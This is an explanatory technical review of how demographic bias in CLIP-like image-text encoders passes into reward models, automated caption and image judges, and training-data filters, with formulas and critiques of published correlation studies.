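# How Bias in Image-Text Encoders Reaches Reward Models, Automated Judges and Data Filters

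## How image-text encoders score, judge and filter images

An image-text encoder is a machine-learning model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. OpenAI released the best-known one, CLIP, in 2021. Developers use CLIP and its successors to select web images for training other models, to grade captioning systems and image generators, and to steer generators such as Stable Diffusion towards images people like.

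CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, and its vectors carry measurable associations with gender, race, age and appearance. A score computed from those vectors may therefore depend on who is in the picture, even when that is irrelevant to the task. Experiments are needed to show whether the bias reaches the finished system, whether it grows along the way, and whether correcting the vectors also corrects the finished system. The answers depend a good deal on how each system uses the encoder.

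### Contrastive training and cosine similarity

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP and a dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs gathered from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each outputs a single vector, called an embedding.

Training runs on batches of N pairs. A batch allows N × N ways of putting an image with a caption, and only N of them are right. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, hence the name "contrastive". Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step sets 32,768 true pairs against more than a billion false ones. For image i the loss is

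loss(i) = −log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

where v is an image embedding, c a caption embedding, and τ a learned "temperature" that sets how much small differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images, and the full loss averages the two.

The similarity here is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a fixed meaning, but suppose an embedding had only two, the first tracking hospital work and the second perceived gender. A photo of a female nurse has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and an otherwise identical photo of a male nurse has (0.8, −0.6). If the caption "a photo of a nurse" has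 the embedding (1, 0), both photos score 0.80. If the caption's embedding tilts slightly toward the woman's photo, to (0.96, 0.28), her photo scores 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936 and the man's scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.600, even though the caption doesn't mention gender. This is an example of attribute bias, a systematic difference in embeddings or scores tied to an attribute that the task did not ask about.

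Contrastive training can teach an encoder this kind of bias. If most web photos with "nurse" in the caption show women, the encoder can lower its loss by using perceived gender to match captions to photos. The loss formula does not distinguish perceived gender from other clues, such as a stethoscope.

The simplest scorer uses the cosine almost as it stands. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions without human captions to compare them with, and proposed

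CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

In the CLIPScore experiments, cosines were never negative and generally fell between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1. The multiplication also enlarges any bias, turning a gap of 0.04 in cosine into a gap of 0.1 in the score. Because CLIP's weights stay frozen, any bias in the embeddings carries over directly into the score.

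### From encoder to reward model

An image can match its prompt and still be ugly, so developers build reward models. A reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a single score used for ranking, selection or training. Most learn from preference data, records showing which image people chose from several.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users typed a prompt, received two generated images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. They used the choices to fine-tune (train further) a large version of CLIP. The result, PickScore, gives image y and prompt x the score

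s(x, y) = T × (E_txt(x) · E_img(y))

E_txt and E_img are the two encoders, and T is CLIP's learned scale, the inverse of the temperature. For a pair of images, the model's predicted probability that a person picks the first is

p̂₁ = exp s(x, y₁) / [exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂)]

and the training loss is

L = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log p̂ᵢ)

with p = (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, (0, 1) for the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Where there is a clear winner, the loss reduces to −log σ(s_winner − s_loser), σ being the logistic function. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, start from that shorter form. Only the difference between the two scores counts.

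Because the scale T multiplies the cosines, even a small bias in the embeddings can decide a comparison. Radford and colleagues capped T at 100. At that cap, two images with cosines of 0.22 and 0.21 score 22 and 21, and the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning.

The loss also doesn't depend on why a person chose an image. If annotators tend to pick images with some trait, giving those images higher scores lowers the loss, whether the trait is sharp focus or a young face.

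This kind of fine-tuning is limited, but it changes the rankings considerably. Kirstain and colleagues ran 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, in less than an hour on eight processors. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) updated only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. Accuracy at predicting users' choices on Pick-a-Pic rose from 60.8% for the original CLIP to 70.5% for PickScore. Random guessing gets 56.8%, and people who had not written the prompts got 68.0%. On the test set of Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 83.3%. A reward model may therefore keep much of what the encoder learned from the web while taking its preferences largely from a few thousand users or a few dozen contractors, so a bias in it could come from either the web data or those people's choices.

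### What the main scorers rest on

The scorers have similar names but are built on different models. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), which adds cross-attention to CLIP. This is a layer that relates parts of the image to individual words of the prompt. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on another image-text model, BLIP, after it scored 65.1% in their tests and CLIP scored 63.0%. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2-VL, a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text as input.

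Two other scorers were developed separately from those trained on preference data. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of reward models, describes VQAScore as the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a linear function of the CLIP image embedding and does not use the prompt.

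| Scorer | Base model | Human judgments behind it | Dependence on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users of a web application | Direct |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices from 57 contractors | Direct |
| MPS | CLIP-H with added cross-attention | 918,315 image pairs, judged on four dimensions | Direct |
| ImageReward | BLIP with added cross-attention | 136,892 comparisons from recruited annotators | None in the base model |
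| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | Linear layer on CLIP-L | Ratings of photographs and generated images | Direct |
| VQAScore | A visual question-answering model | No preference data | Varies with the question-answering model |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million comparisons | Through the choice of photographs |

CLIP is still the usual foundation for image scorers in research published in 2026. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested six scorers, four of which are CLIP or its direct descendants. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested five preference models, three of them built on CLIP, in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still presents CLIPScore as a metric for captions of traffic scenes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) also uses the older preference data, fitting personal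 reward models to the recorded choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

Accuracy is a good reason to move away from CLIP. When Ma and colleagues trained different base models under the same conditions, Qwen2-VL-7B predicted 76.9% of the choices in their new test set and CLIP predicted 63.5%. The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B predicted 66.3% and did worse than CLIP on the three older test sets, so the gain seems to come at least partly from model size, not just from the change of architecture.

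Replacing CLIP with a new base model does not remove all of CLIP's influence. Ma and colleagues selected the real photographs in HPSv3's training data by taking the top 10% in each category by aesthetic-predictor score, which left 57,759 images. That predictor is based on CLIP, so CLIP helped define what a good photograph is for HPSv3, which does not contain CLIP. Developers of multimodal language models also often start from an image encoder that had contrastive training, so a model without CLIP may still contain a contrastively trained encoder.

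OpenCLIP, the open reproduction of CLIP behind HPSv2, also depends on OpenAI's CLIP. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-text pairs used to train OpenCLIP models, was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. Agreement between a CLIP scorer and an OpenCLIP scorer is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models.

### Filtering, evaluation and optimisation

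**Filtering** happens before training. An embedding filter keeps or drops each training example according to a score computed from embeddings. For image-caption pairs, the natural rule is to keep a pair if the cosine similarity of its embeddings exceeds a threshold. To collect attractive pictures, a filter can use an aesthetic score instead, as in the selection of photographs for HPSv3. Wu and colleagues note that the aesthetic predictor was also used to clean Stable Diffusion's training data. Filtering can change who appears in the remaining data.

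In **evaluation**, the scorer replaces human judges. CLIPScore grades captions, though it makes errors tied to gender, and reward models rank image generators by their average scores. Some metrics match human rankings much better than others. Ma and colleagues compared several metrics with human rankings of image generators and found rank correlations of 0.30 for CLIP, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.94 for HPSv3. They used their own benchmark, which probably inflates the HPSv3 figure.

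**Optimisation** makes the heaviest demands on a score. The mildest version generates several images and keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator as it was. Kirstain and colleagues found that people preferred PickScore's selections to CLIP's 71.3% of the time. A stronger version changes the random noise from which a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into a picture by removing it step by step) begins. Abdel Magid and colleagues use one such method, ReNO, which searches for

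ε* = argmax over ε of R(G(ε, p), p)

where ε is the starting noise, p the prompt, G the generator and R the reward model. The search moves the noise repeatedly in the direction that raises the reward, with a penalty term to keep it in a reasonable range. The generator's weights do not change.

The third version changes the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues found that, over 40 steps of noise removal, ImageReward scores were uniformly low up to about step 15 and separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. Their method, ReFL, stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image, and adjusts the generator so that the prediction scores higher. It also includes the ordinary training loss to keep the generator from overfitting to the reward.

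In evaluation, a small attribute bias shifts a score once, but an optimiser can exploit the same bias at every step because doing so raises the score. A developer who reports results from the scorer used for optimisation, or from a closely related one, will also have trouble noticing the bias.

### Three places where a bias can enter

Bias in a score, or in a picture from a system that uses such scores, can come from the encoder, the preference data or the image generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues give a similar list of possible sources for reward models, which also includes the prompts and the training procedure. A fix to the wrong component may therefore leave the bias in place.

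Before any fine-tuning, researchers can give the encoder matched images, made to differ mainly in one attribute, and compare the scores. If the reward model later shows the same gap in the same direction, it is plausible that it inherited the gap from the encoder, but web captions and human annotators may also share a prejudice and produce the same gap independently. Bias transfer in the strict sense means that bias in the pretrained model causes bias in the system built from it. To show this, researchers need to change the encoder, repeat the fine-tuning on the same preference data, and check whether the gap changes.

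A bias from the preference data is absent or weak in the original encoder, appears after fine-tuning, and should reappear when researchers train another encoder on the same data. Mannering and colleagues come close to testing this by including CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor as controls. They edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, but not in either control. HPSv3 does not contain CLIP, so a shared encoder cannot easily explain the pattern. CLIP is the better control because the aesthetic predictor learned from human ratings of images rather than pairwise preferences, as Wu and colleagues record, and ratings also reflect taste.

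The generator is probably the source of a bias that appears when no scorer is used, for instance when neutral prompts alone produce mostly men. Optimisation experiments need a further check, because changing the starting noise may alter a face whatever the reward. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore add a reward that only favours fine-grained detail and was not trained on any data. If perceived race or gender also drifts under this reward, that drift cannot come from human preferences.

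Generators also affect the preference data. Pick-a-Pic users chose between pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. If a generator drew older faces with more distortions, users who rejected distorted pictures would train the reward model to give lower scores to older faces, even if those users didn't dislike older faces. Using real photographs of comparable quality is one way to avoid this problem.

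In existing systems, the three sources partly overlap. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to read prompts and was trained on LAION images. A bias that seems to originate in the generator may therefore have come from an encoder at an earlier stage.

### Why amplification needs a baseline

To say that a system amplifies a bias is to say that the bias is larger at one stage than at another, and the result depends on what one takes as the earlier stage. The clearest demonstration is by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, who compared the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures with that of its training images for 62 occupations. Their measure is

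A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images for an occupation and T the percentage among the training images. It counts how much further the output lies from an even split than the training data did.

Women made up 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption and 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. But captions often state gender, especially when it goes against expectation. For example, 68% of the captions for pictures of female mechanics contained an explicit gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", never contain one. Among the engineer training images whose captions also lacked gender words, about 10% showed women, so the amplification relative to that baseline is about zero.

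Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, with four prompts and 500 images per prompt and occupation, and changed the baseline step by step:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
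| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure partly reflects captions that name a gender, which the generator follows 98.41% of the time, so training and output are bound to agree. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05, which is the fairer estimate of what the model adds when the texts match. This is small, but statistical tests still rejected zero amplification when the texts were identical. Amplification also varied with the prompt. Under the matched baseline of 4.35, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" an occupation and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" it.

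The study cannot measure how much CLIP contributes. Stable Diffusion encodes every prompt with CLIP's text encoder, but OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers cannot compare the encoder with the data it was trained on. Seshadri and colleagues also used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in both sets of images. They cite its high accuracy on that task, but any errors it makes for particular occupations would affect the measurement.

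Reward models require the same care, and they have more possible baselines. Researchers could compare a gap in PickScore with the gap in the original CLIP, the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, or the make-up of the images those users had to choose from. The same scores could count as amplified relative to CLIP but faithful to the users' choices. The scales also differ. A one-point gap in PickScore corresponds to a much smaller gap in raw cosine, so comparing the two directly would mistake a difference in units for amplification. Abdel Magid and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each model's scores to the same mean and spread before comparing them.

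## Correlations between an encoder's bias and bias in its downstream uses

A simple way to look for bias transfer is to measure bias in an encoder and in the output of a system that uses it, then check whether the two are correlated. Studies that do this disagree sharply. Correlations average 0.83 for retrieval, where the system uses the embeddings as they are, but most are weak for captioning and question answering, where developers train further components on top of the encoder. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies correlate different things.

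### Two measures of bias in embeddings

The single-category embedding association test, or SC-EAT, measures whether one item, such as a photo of a face, lies closer to one set of words or images than to another. If w is the item's embedding, and A and B are sets of embeddings for (say) pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect size is

d(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / SD of cos(w, x) over A and B together

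Suppose a photo has cosine similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 with three pleasant words, and 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 with three unpleasant ones. The means are 0.23 and 0.20, a gap of 0.03. The standard deviation of all six cosines is 0.0187, so the effect size is d = 0.03 / 0.0187 = 1.60. The test is modeled on one from psychology, where researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so d would still be 1.60 if the six cosines were ten times closer together. The effect size shows how cleanly an encoder separates the two sets for a given item, but not how many points of CLIPScore or PickScore the difference amounts to.

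MaxSkew@k works on search results instead. A researcher takes a collection of face images and a description that mentions no protected attribute, such as "a smart person", and retrieves the k images with the highest cosines. Then

MaxSkew@k = max over groups a of log(fₐ / f′ₐ)

where fₐ is group a's share of the k retrieved images and f′ₐ its share of the whole collection. If men make up half the collection and 60% of the results, MaxSkew@k is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. Proportional results give 0. Because the formula keeps only the most over-represented group, it can understate exclusion. If one of seven equally large groups vanished from the results and the other six divided its places equally, the score would be log(7/6) = 0.15, lower than for the 60–40 split.

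### Retrieval with unchanged embeddings

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues compared SC-EAT scores with retrieval results for three encoders: a small CLIP, a larger CLIP and BLIP-2. They studied six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women) using the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. They blended pairs of portraits within each group to make 1,000 images per group.

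In the main experiment, they first computed each portrait's SC-EAT score against the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words in a lexicon of about 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness. They put the words in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". They then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the portrait and averaged the human ratings of the words in them. For the 1,000 portraits of a group, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the portraits in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

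Seven more experiments changed what went in and what came out:

| Query | Retrieved items | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Photo with a pleasantness rating | Words with pleasantness ratings | 0.84 |
| Word with a pleasantness rating | Photos with pleasantness ratings | 0.87 |
| Portrait | Phrases naming a group | 0.94 |
| Phrase naming a group | Portraits | 0.76 |
| Portrait | Words with pleasantness ratings | 0.81 |
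| Phrase naming a group | Photos with pleasantness ratings | 0.78 |
| Photo with a pleasantness rating | Phrases naming a group | 0.91 |
| Word with a pleasantness rating | Portraits | 0.78 |

Across models and groups, this gives 114 analyses, with a mean correlation of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The 42 analyses in the top four rows are baselines. They test, for example, whether portraits of Black women retrieve phrases about Black women, which measures recognition more than prejudice. The other 72 test associations between groups and pleasantness, and their correlations are nearly as high.

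A high correlation is partly built into this design. The SC-EAT score and the retrieval results come from the same cosines, and the 50 words in the test also belong to the lexicon being searched. A portrait close to the 25 most pleasant words will usually be close to other pleasant words too, so they will appear among its 500 nearest sentences. The result is therefore good evidence that a short embedding test predicts what the same embeddings will retrieve, but much weaker evidence that bias passes from an encoder into a separate system. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causality, but argue that the link is not trivial, because its strength differs between groups.

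Some of those differences are large. When BLIP-2 retrieved portraits for phrases naming a group, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. When it retrieved photos with pleasantness ratings for the same kind of phrase, the correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. An auditor who tested only the embeddings would predict bias in retrieval well for some groups and poorly for others. Results for a group with a low correlation may still be skewed in ways that the words or images in the test do not capture.

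Ghate and colleagues suggest that writers tend to mention a woman's race when she is Black but not when she is White, which would give the encoder a sharper representation of "Black woman" than of "White woman". Their evidence is how often such phrases appear in Google's book corpus, which is only loosely related to web captions. The explanation also fits only one of the two BLIP-2 results, because the correlation was weaker for White women in one and stronger in the other.

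A correlation within a group also does not measure differences between groups. If an encoder placed every portrait of Black women slightly closer to unpleasant words, the order of those portraits would stay the same, and so would the correlation. The average association with pleasantness in the embeddings did differ between groups. On a standardised scale, it was −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, 0.44 for White men and 1.21 for Asian women. The correlation of 0.83 does not show whether gaps of this size reappear in the search results.

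The larger CLIP often had higher correlations than the smaller one, for example 0.88 against 0.78 for portraits of White women. Ghate and colleagues take this as a sign that bias propagates more strongly as models grow. But they tested only two sizes of CLIP, and the difference could equally mean that the larger model's embeddings are less noisy. Less noise would also raise the baseline correlations, and the correlation in the baseline that matches photos to words did rise from 0.80 to 0.88.

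### Retrieval's opposite: training on top of the encoder

Earlier work on language models had already examined whether bias survives further training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers first trained a language model to be less biased, then fine-tuned it on tasks such as hate speech detection and occupation prediction without taking further steps to reduce bias. The fine-tuned models kept part of the earlier reduction in bias.

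Steed, Panda and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They found that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards, and that bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more. However, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues point out in *From Global to Local* (2025) that when Steed and colleagues altered the bias of the fine-tuning data, the results changed only for models without pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to have had some lasting effect, even if a bias score taken beforehand did not predict it.

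In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) gave versions of LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP an extra round of pretraining in which neutral words gradually replaced gendered ones, so that "a woman walking her dog" became "a person walking their dog". They then fine-tuned the original and neutral versions on the same tasks. The neutral pretraining had no consistent effect on gender bias in the answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, bias amplification fell for ALBEF and rose for BLIP.

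Even so, in most models the neutral pretraining narrowed the accuracy gaps among images of men, women and people of unstated gender, both on one question-answering benchmark and on retrieval. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias and fairness need separate measurements. A change to the encoder can thus help users without changing the bias score it was meant to improve. Most of the study's results come from single training runs, and the few models trained more than once varied considerably between runs.

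In one of their retrieval results, all the models returned about twice as many images of men as of women when given captions without gendered words. The validation images included 345 labelled male and 207 labelled female, so much of that imbalance was already in the collection, and this result also needs to be compared with a baseline.

Ramos and colleagues then ran the broadest test for CLIP. They measured bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar general accuracy (between 60% and 65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small two-layer network. They trained only this network, using the same data and settings for every system.

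Before the adaptation, the researchers measured bias with MaxSkew@1000 and with differences between groups in how often CLIP found the correct caption for an image. Afterwards, they measured group differences in the quality of captions and answers, and how strongly the answers or wording were associated with a person's gender or skin tone. One of these association measures tests whether a classifier can guess the gender of the person in a picture more easily from generated captions than from human ones.

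Combining the measures and attributes gave 28 correlation studies. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and most were weak. The highest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias downstream. The direction of a gap also did not carry over reliably, so a CLIP model that did better on lighter-skinned people did not necessarily produce a system with the same advantage.

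With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study is good evidence against a strong and general link between these bias scores, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Converging representations and unstable rankings

Ramos and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to convergence among the models. To measure how each model arranges images, they computed the similarity of every pair of images in a test set, then compared these results between models. The average similarity between models was 0.940 for the original CLIP embeddings and 0.994 for the outputs of the trained connectors, while the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. They argue that each connector has to produce vectors that the same fixed language model can use, so the ten systems end up with nearly the same arrangement and therefore nearly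 the same biases.

The original bias may still matter despite the clear convergence. The ten CLIP models already had a similarity of 0.940 when their bias scores differed, so models can be very similar by this measure and still treat groups differently. A difference confined to perceived gender would be a small part of the comparison, because most of the variation between images comes from their content.

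Convergence also doesn't measure how much bias the systems share. All 29 CLIP models learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a collection of web images and captions. If they all learned the same stereotype from this data and passed it on equally, the ten finished systems would all be biased, but there would be no correlation because the models would not differ in bias.

Another reason for weak correlations is that a model's bias score depends on the test images. Ramos and colleagues clustered 4,614 photos of people by each CLIP model's embeddings and kept five groups of at least 100 images on which the models broadly agreed. They ranked the 29 models by gender bias on each group and on the whole set. The rank correlation with the whole set was 0.59 for watermarked photos, 0.29 for music, 0.16 for people walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias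 overall had the highest on guitar photos.

Small groups give noisy scores, which may account for some of this, but the practical problem remains. If the ranking of encoders changes between two sets of photos, a ranking from portraits may not match one from captions of street scenes, even if every encoder passes on all its bias. A developer choosing the least biased encoder for a product would need to test candidates on images like those the product will handle.

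### Where fine-tuned reward models fall

How a system uses the embedding explains much of the difference between the retrieval and captioning results. In retrieval, the cosine directly determines the output, so a bias in the cosine appears in the results. In captioning, a trained connector transforms the embedding, and a language model with its own biases generates the text. Language models show a similar pattern. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier work found no significant transfer through fine-tuning, but reports that biases do transfer when users prompt a model without changing its weights. It also uses the same metrics before and after, which removes one common reason for weak correlations.

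The studies also differ in that Ghate and colleagues compared images within one model, whereas Ramos and colleagues compared models with each other. Both findings could hold for the same encoder if its embeddings predicted exactly which portraits retrieve unpleasant words, but its overall bias score did not predict how biased it would be relative to other encoders after adaptation. A fairer comparison would compute the correlation across the same set of models twice, once for retrieval with unchanged embeddings and once after training.

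CLIPScore and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor belong with retrieval because both use the embeddings unchanged. The aesthetic predictor's linear function can still give a lot of weight or very little to a direction that tracks age or gender, depending on the human ratings it was fitted to, but it can only use information that the embedding contains.

PickScore and HPSv2 fall in between. Their training changes CLIP's weights, which Ramos and colleagues kept fixed. But their output is still a scaled cosine, their training is short, and they have no fixed language model to draw different encoders towards a common arrangement. A gap in CLIP is therefore more likely to persist in these reward models than in a captioning system. HPSv3, which uses a multimodal language model, is more like the captioning systems.

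Training on preference data could still overwrite CLIP's biases. Wang and Russakovsky's *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that pretraining bias affected fine-tuned vision models only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased. Preference datasets are large, but their creators did not balance them by the race, gender or age of the people shown. These reward models may therefore inherit CLIP's biases, though the correlation studies did not test any of them.

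### What predicts bias in the encoder

If an encoder's bias can reach the finished product, developers need to know which encoders are more biased, and why. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models that differed in training data, architecture and size. They used a version of the embedding association test that divides the difference between two groups' average associations by the standard deviation across the groups' members. Running 26 tests on each model gave 3,406 effect sizes.

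Only the training dataset significantly predicted effect size; architecture, number of parameters and amount of data did not. Effect sizes were higher for models trained on DFN (by 0.608), CommonPool (0.399), DataComp (0.360), OpenAI's dataset (0.351) and LAION (0.333) than for models trained on CC12M. CC12M's creators replaced people's names with "person", while DFN's image-caption pairs were selected by a neural network.

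Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for quality tends to raise bias, especially when a neural network does the filtering. The results support this only in part. DFN has a notably high coefficient, but DataComp, a filtered version of CommonPool, has a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool. More importantly, the analysis pools tests of race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers are more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. A higher effect size on flowers and insects is not a social bias and may just reflect a better encoder.

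The same caution applies to their finding that more biased models often perform better. On a suite of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, performance correlated at 0.44 to 0.69 with the flower-insect effect and at 0.71 to 0.82 with the instrument-weapon effect. Most correlations for race and age were not significant. The significant ones for gender were negative, at −0.51 and −0.27. A positive score in the gender test means that women are closer to pleasant words than men are, so these negative correlations suggest that better models favoured women less. The evidence does not show that greater accuracy generally brings more social bias.

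Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, made a smaller but more controlled comparison. They took OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP in two encoder sizes, B/32 and the larger L/14, with OpenCLIP trained on either 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. One test recorded how often each encoder matched a face to a crime-related caption, such as "a photo of a thief". Their "Max Skew" differs from MaxSkew@k. It is the relative gap between two groups: if an encoder gives the label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the score is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.50. For race, they averaged it over all pairs of groups. FairFace contains cropped faces, and PATA shows people in scenes such as offices:

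| Encoder and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, OpenAI 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP L/14, OpenAI 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

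The larger encoder has lower gender skew than the smaller one among OpenAI's models, but higher gender skew among models trained on LAION-400M. This difference supports the claim that the data's source matters. Al Sahili and colleagues state other conclusions more firmly than their numbers support. They write that more LAION data uniformly increases bias, yet the larger encoder's gender figure on PATA falls from 3.10 to 1.24. They also write in their abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness, but the larger encoder's gender skew on this test is roughly ten times higher with LAION.

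Several comparisons also change direction between FairFace and PATA, much as rankings changed between groups of photos in the study by Ramos and colleagues. The encoders chose crime-related captions for only 3% to 13% of the faces, so a few images can change a relative gap substantially. Each row covers only one trained model, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of the differences.

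*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 194 models. It measures each model's accuracy on the subgroup that model handles worst. One task was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair in celebrity photos, where blond men are usually the hardest subgroup. The other was to classify cars shown against misleading backgrounds and next to misleading objects. The number of parameters correlated at 0.68 with performance on ordinary image recognition, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on the hair task and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on the car task. The correlations for the amount of training data were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41, in the same order.

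When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones gained 2.63 percentage points on ordinary recognition but lost 0.56 on hair and 4.22 on cars. This agrees with the finding of the 131-model study by Ghate and colleagues that a larger encoder is not reliably less biased. The two studies appear to disagree about curated data. Models trained on the largest DFN dataset had the best average worst-group accuracy on hair in the Sarridis study, 86.2%, but DFN had the highest bias coefficient in the Ghate study.

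The results disagree largely because the tests measure different things. The hair-colour test has correct answers, and an encoder that recognises hair colour well in blond men can still place women's photos closer to pleasant words than men's. The association test, which measures that closeness, is more relevant to a reward model, because no correct answer justifies scoring one person's face higher than another's in an otherwise equal picture. The benefit of curation also varies by test. Filtering CommonPool into DataComp at a scale of one billion pairs coincided with a rise from 52.7% to 81.1% on hair colour, but the result on cars stayed at 62.0%.

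These comparisons are between whole datasets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines the contents of one, using a person detector to find people in its images and trained classifiers to label perceived gender and race or ethnicity for 199.9 million of them. About 42% of the detected people were labelled male and 35% female. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled male was 57% above its baseline, the share perceived as Black was 51% above, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% above.

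Girrbach and colleagues compared gender bias in the data with gender bias in the models for 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Among the captions containing each word, they kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer the word's CLIP embedding lay to photos of women than to photos of men, using the same kind of standardised difference as SC-EAT. A straight line fitted to the two numbers explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across the words, depending on the test photos. The figure was highest for photos from LAION, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For pictures generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion, a line fitted the same way explained 63% and 64% of the variation in gender bias.

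These percentages describe differences between words. The words CLIP associates most with women tend to be the ones that appear most often with pictures of women. If CLIP leaned towards men by the same amount for every word, the fitted line would shift but the percentages would not change. The gender labels came from a fine-tuned image-text encoder, which sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If it makes the same errors as CLIP, the link will look somewhat stronger than it is.

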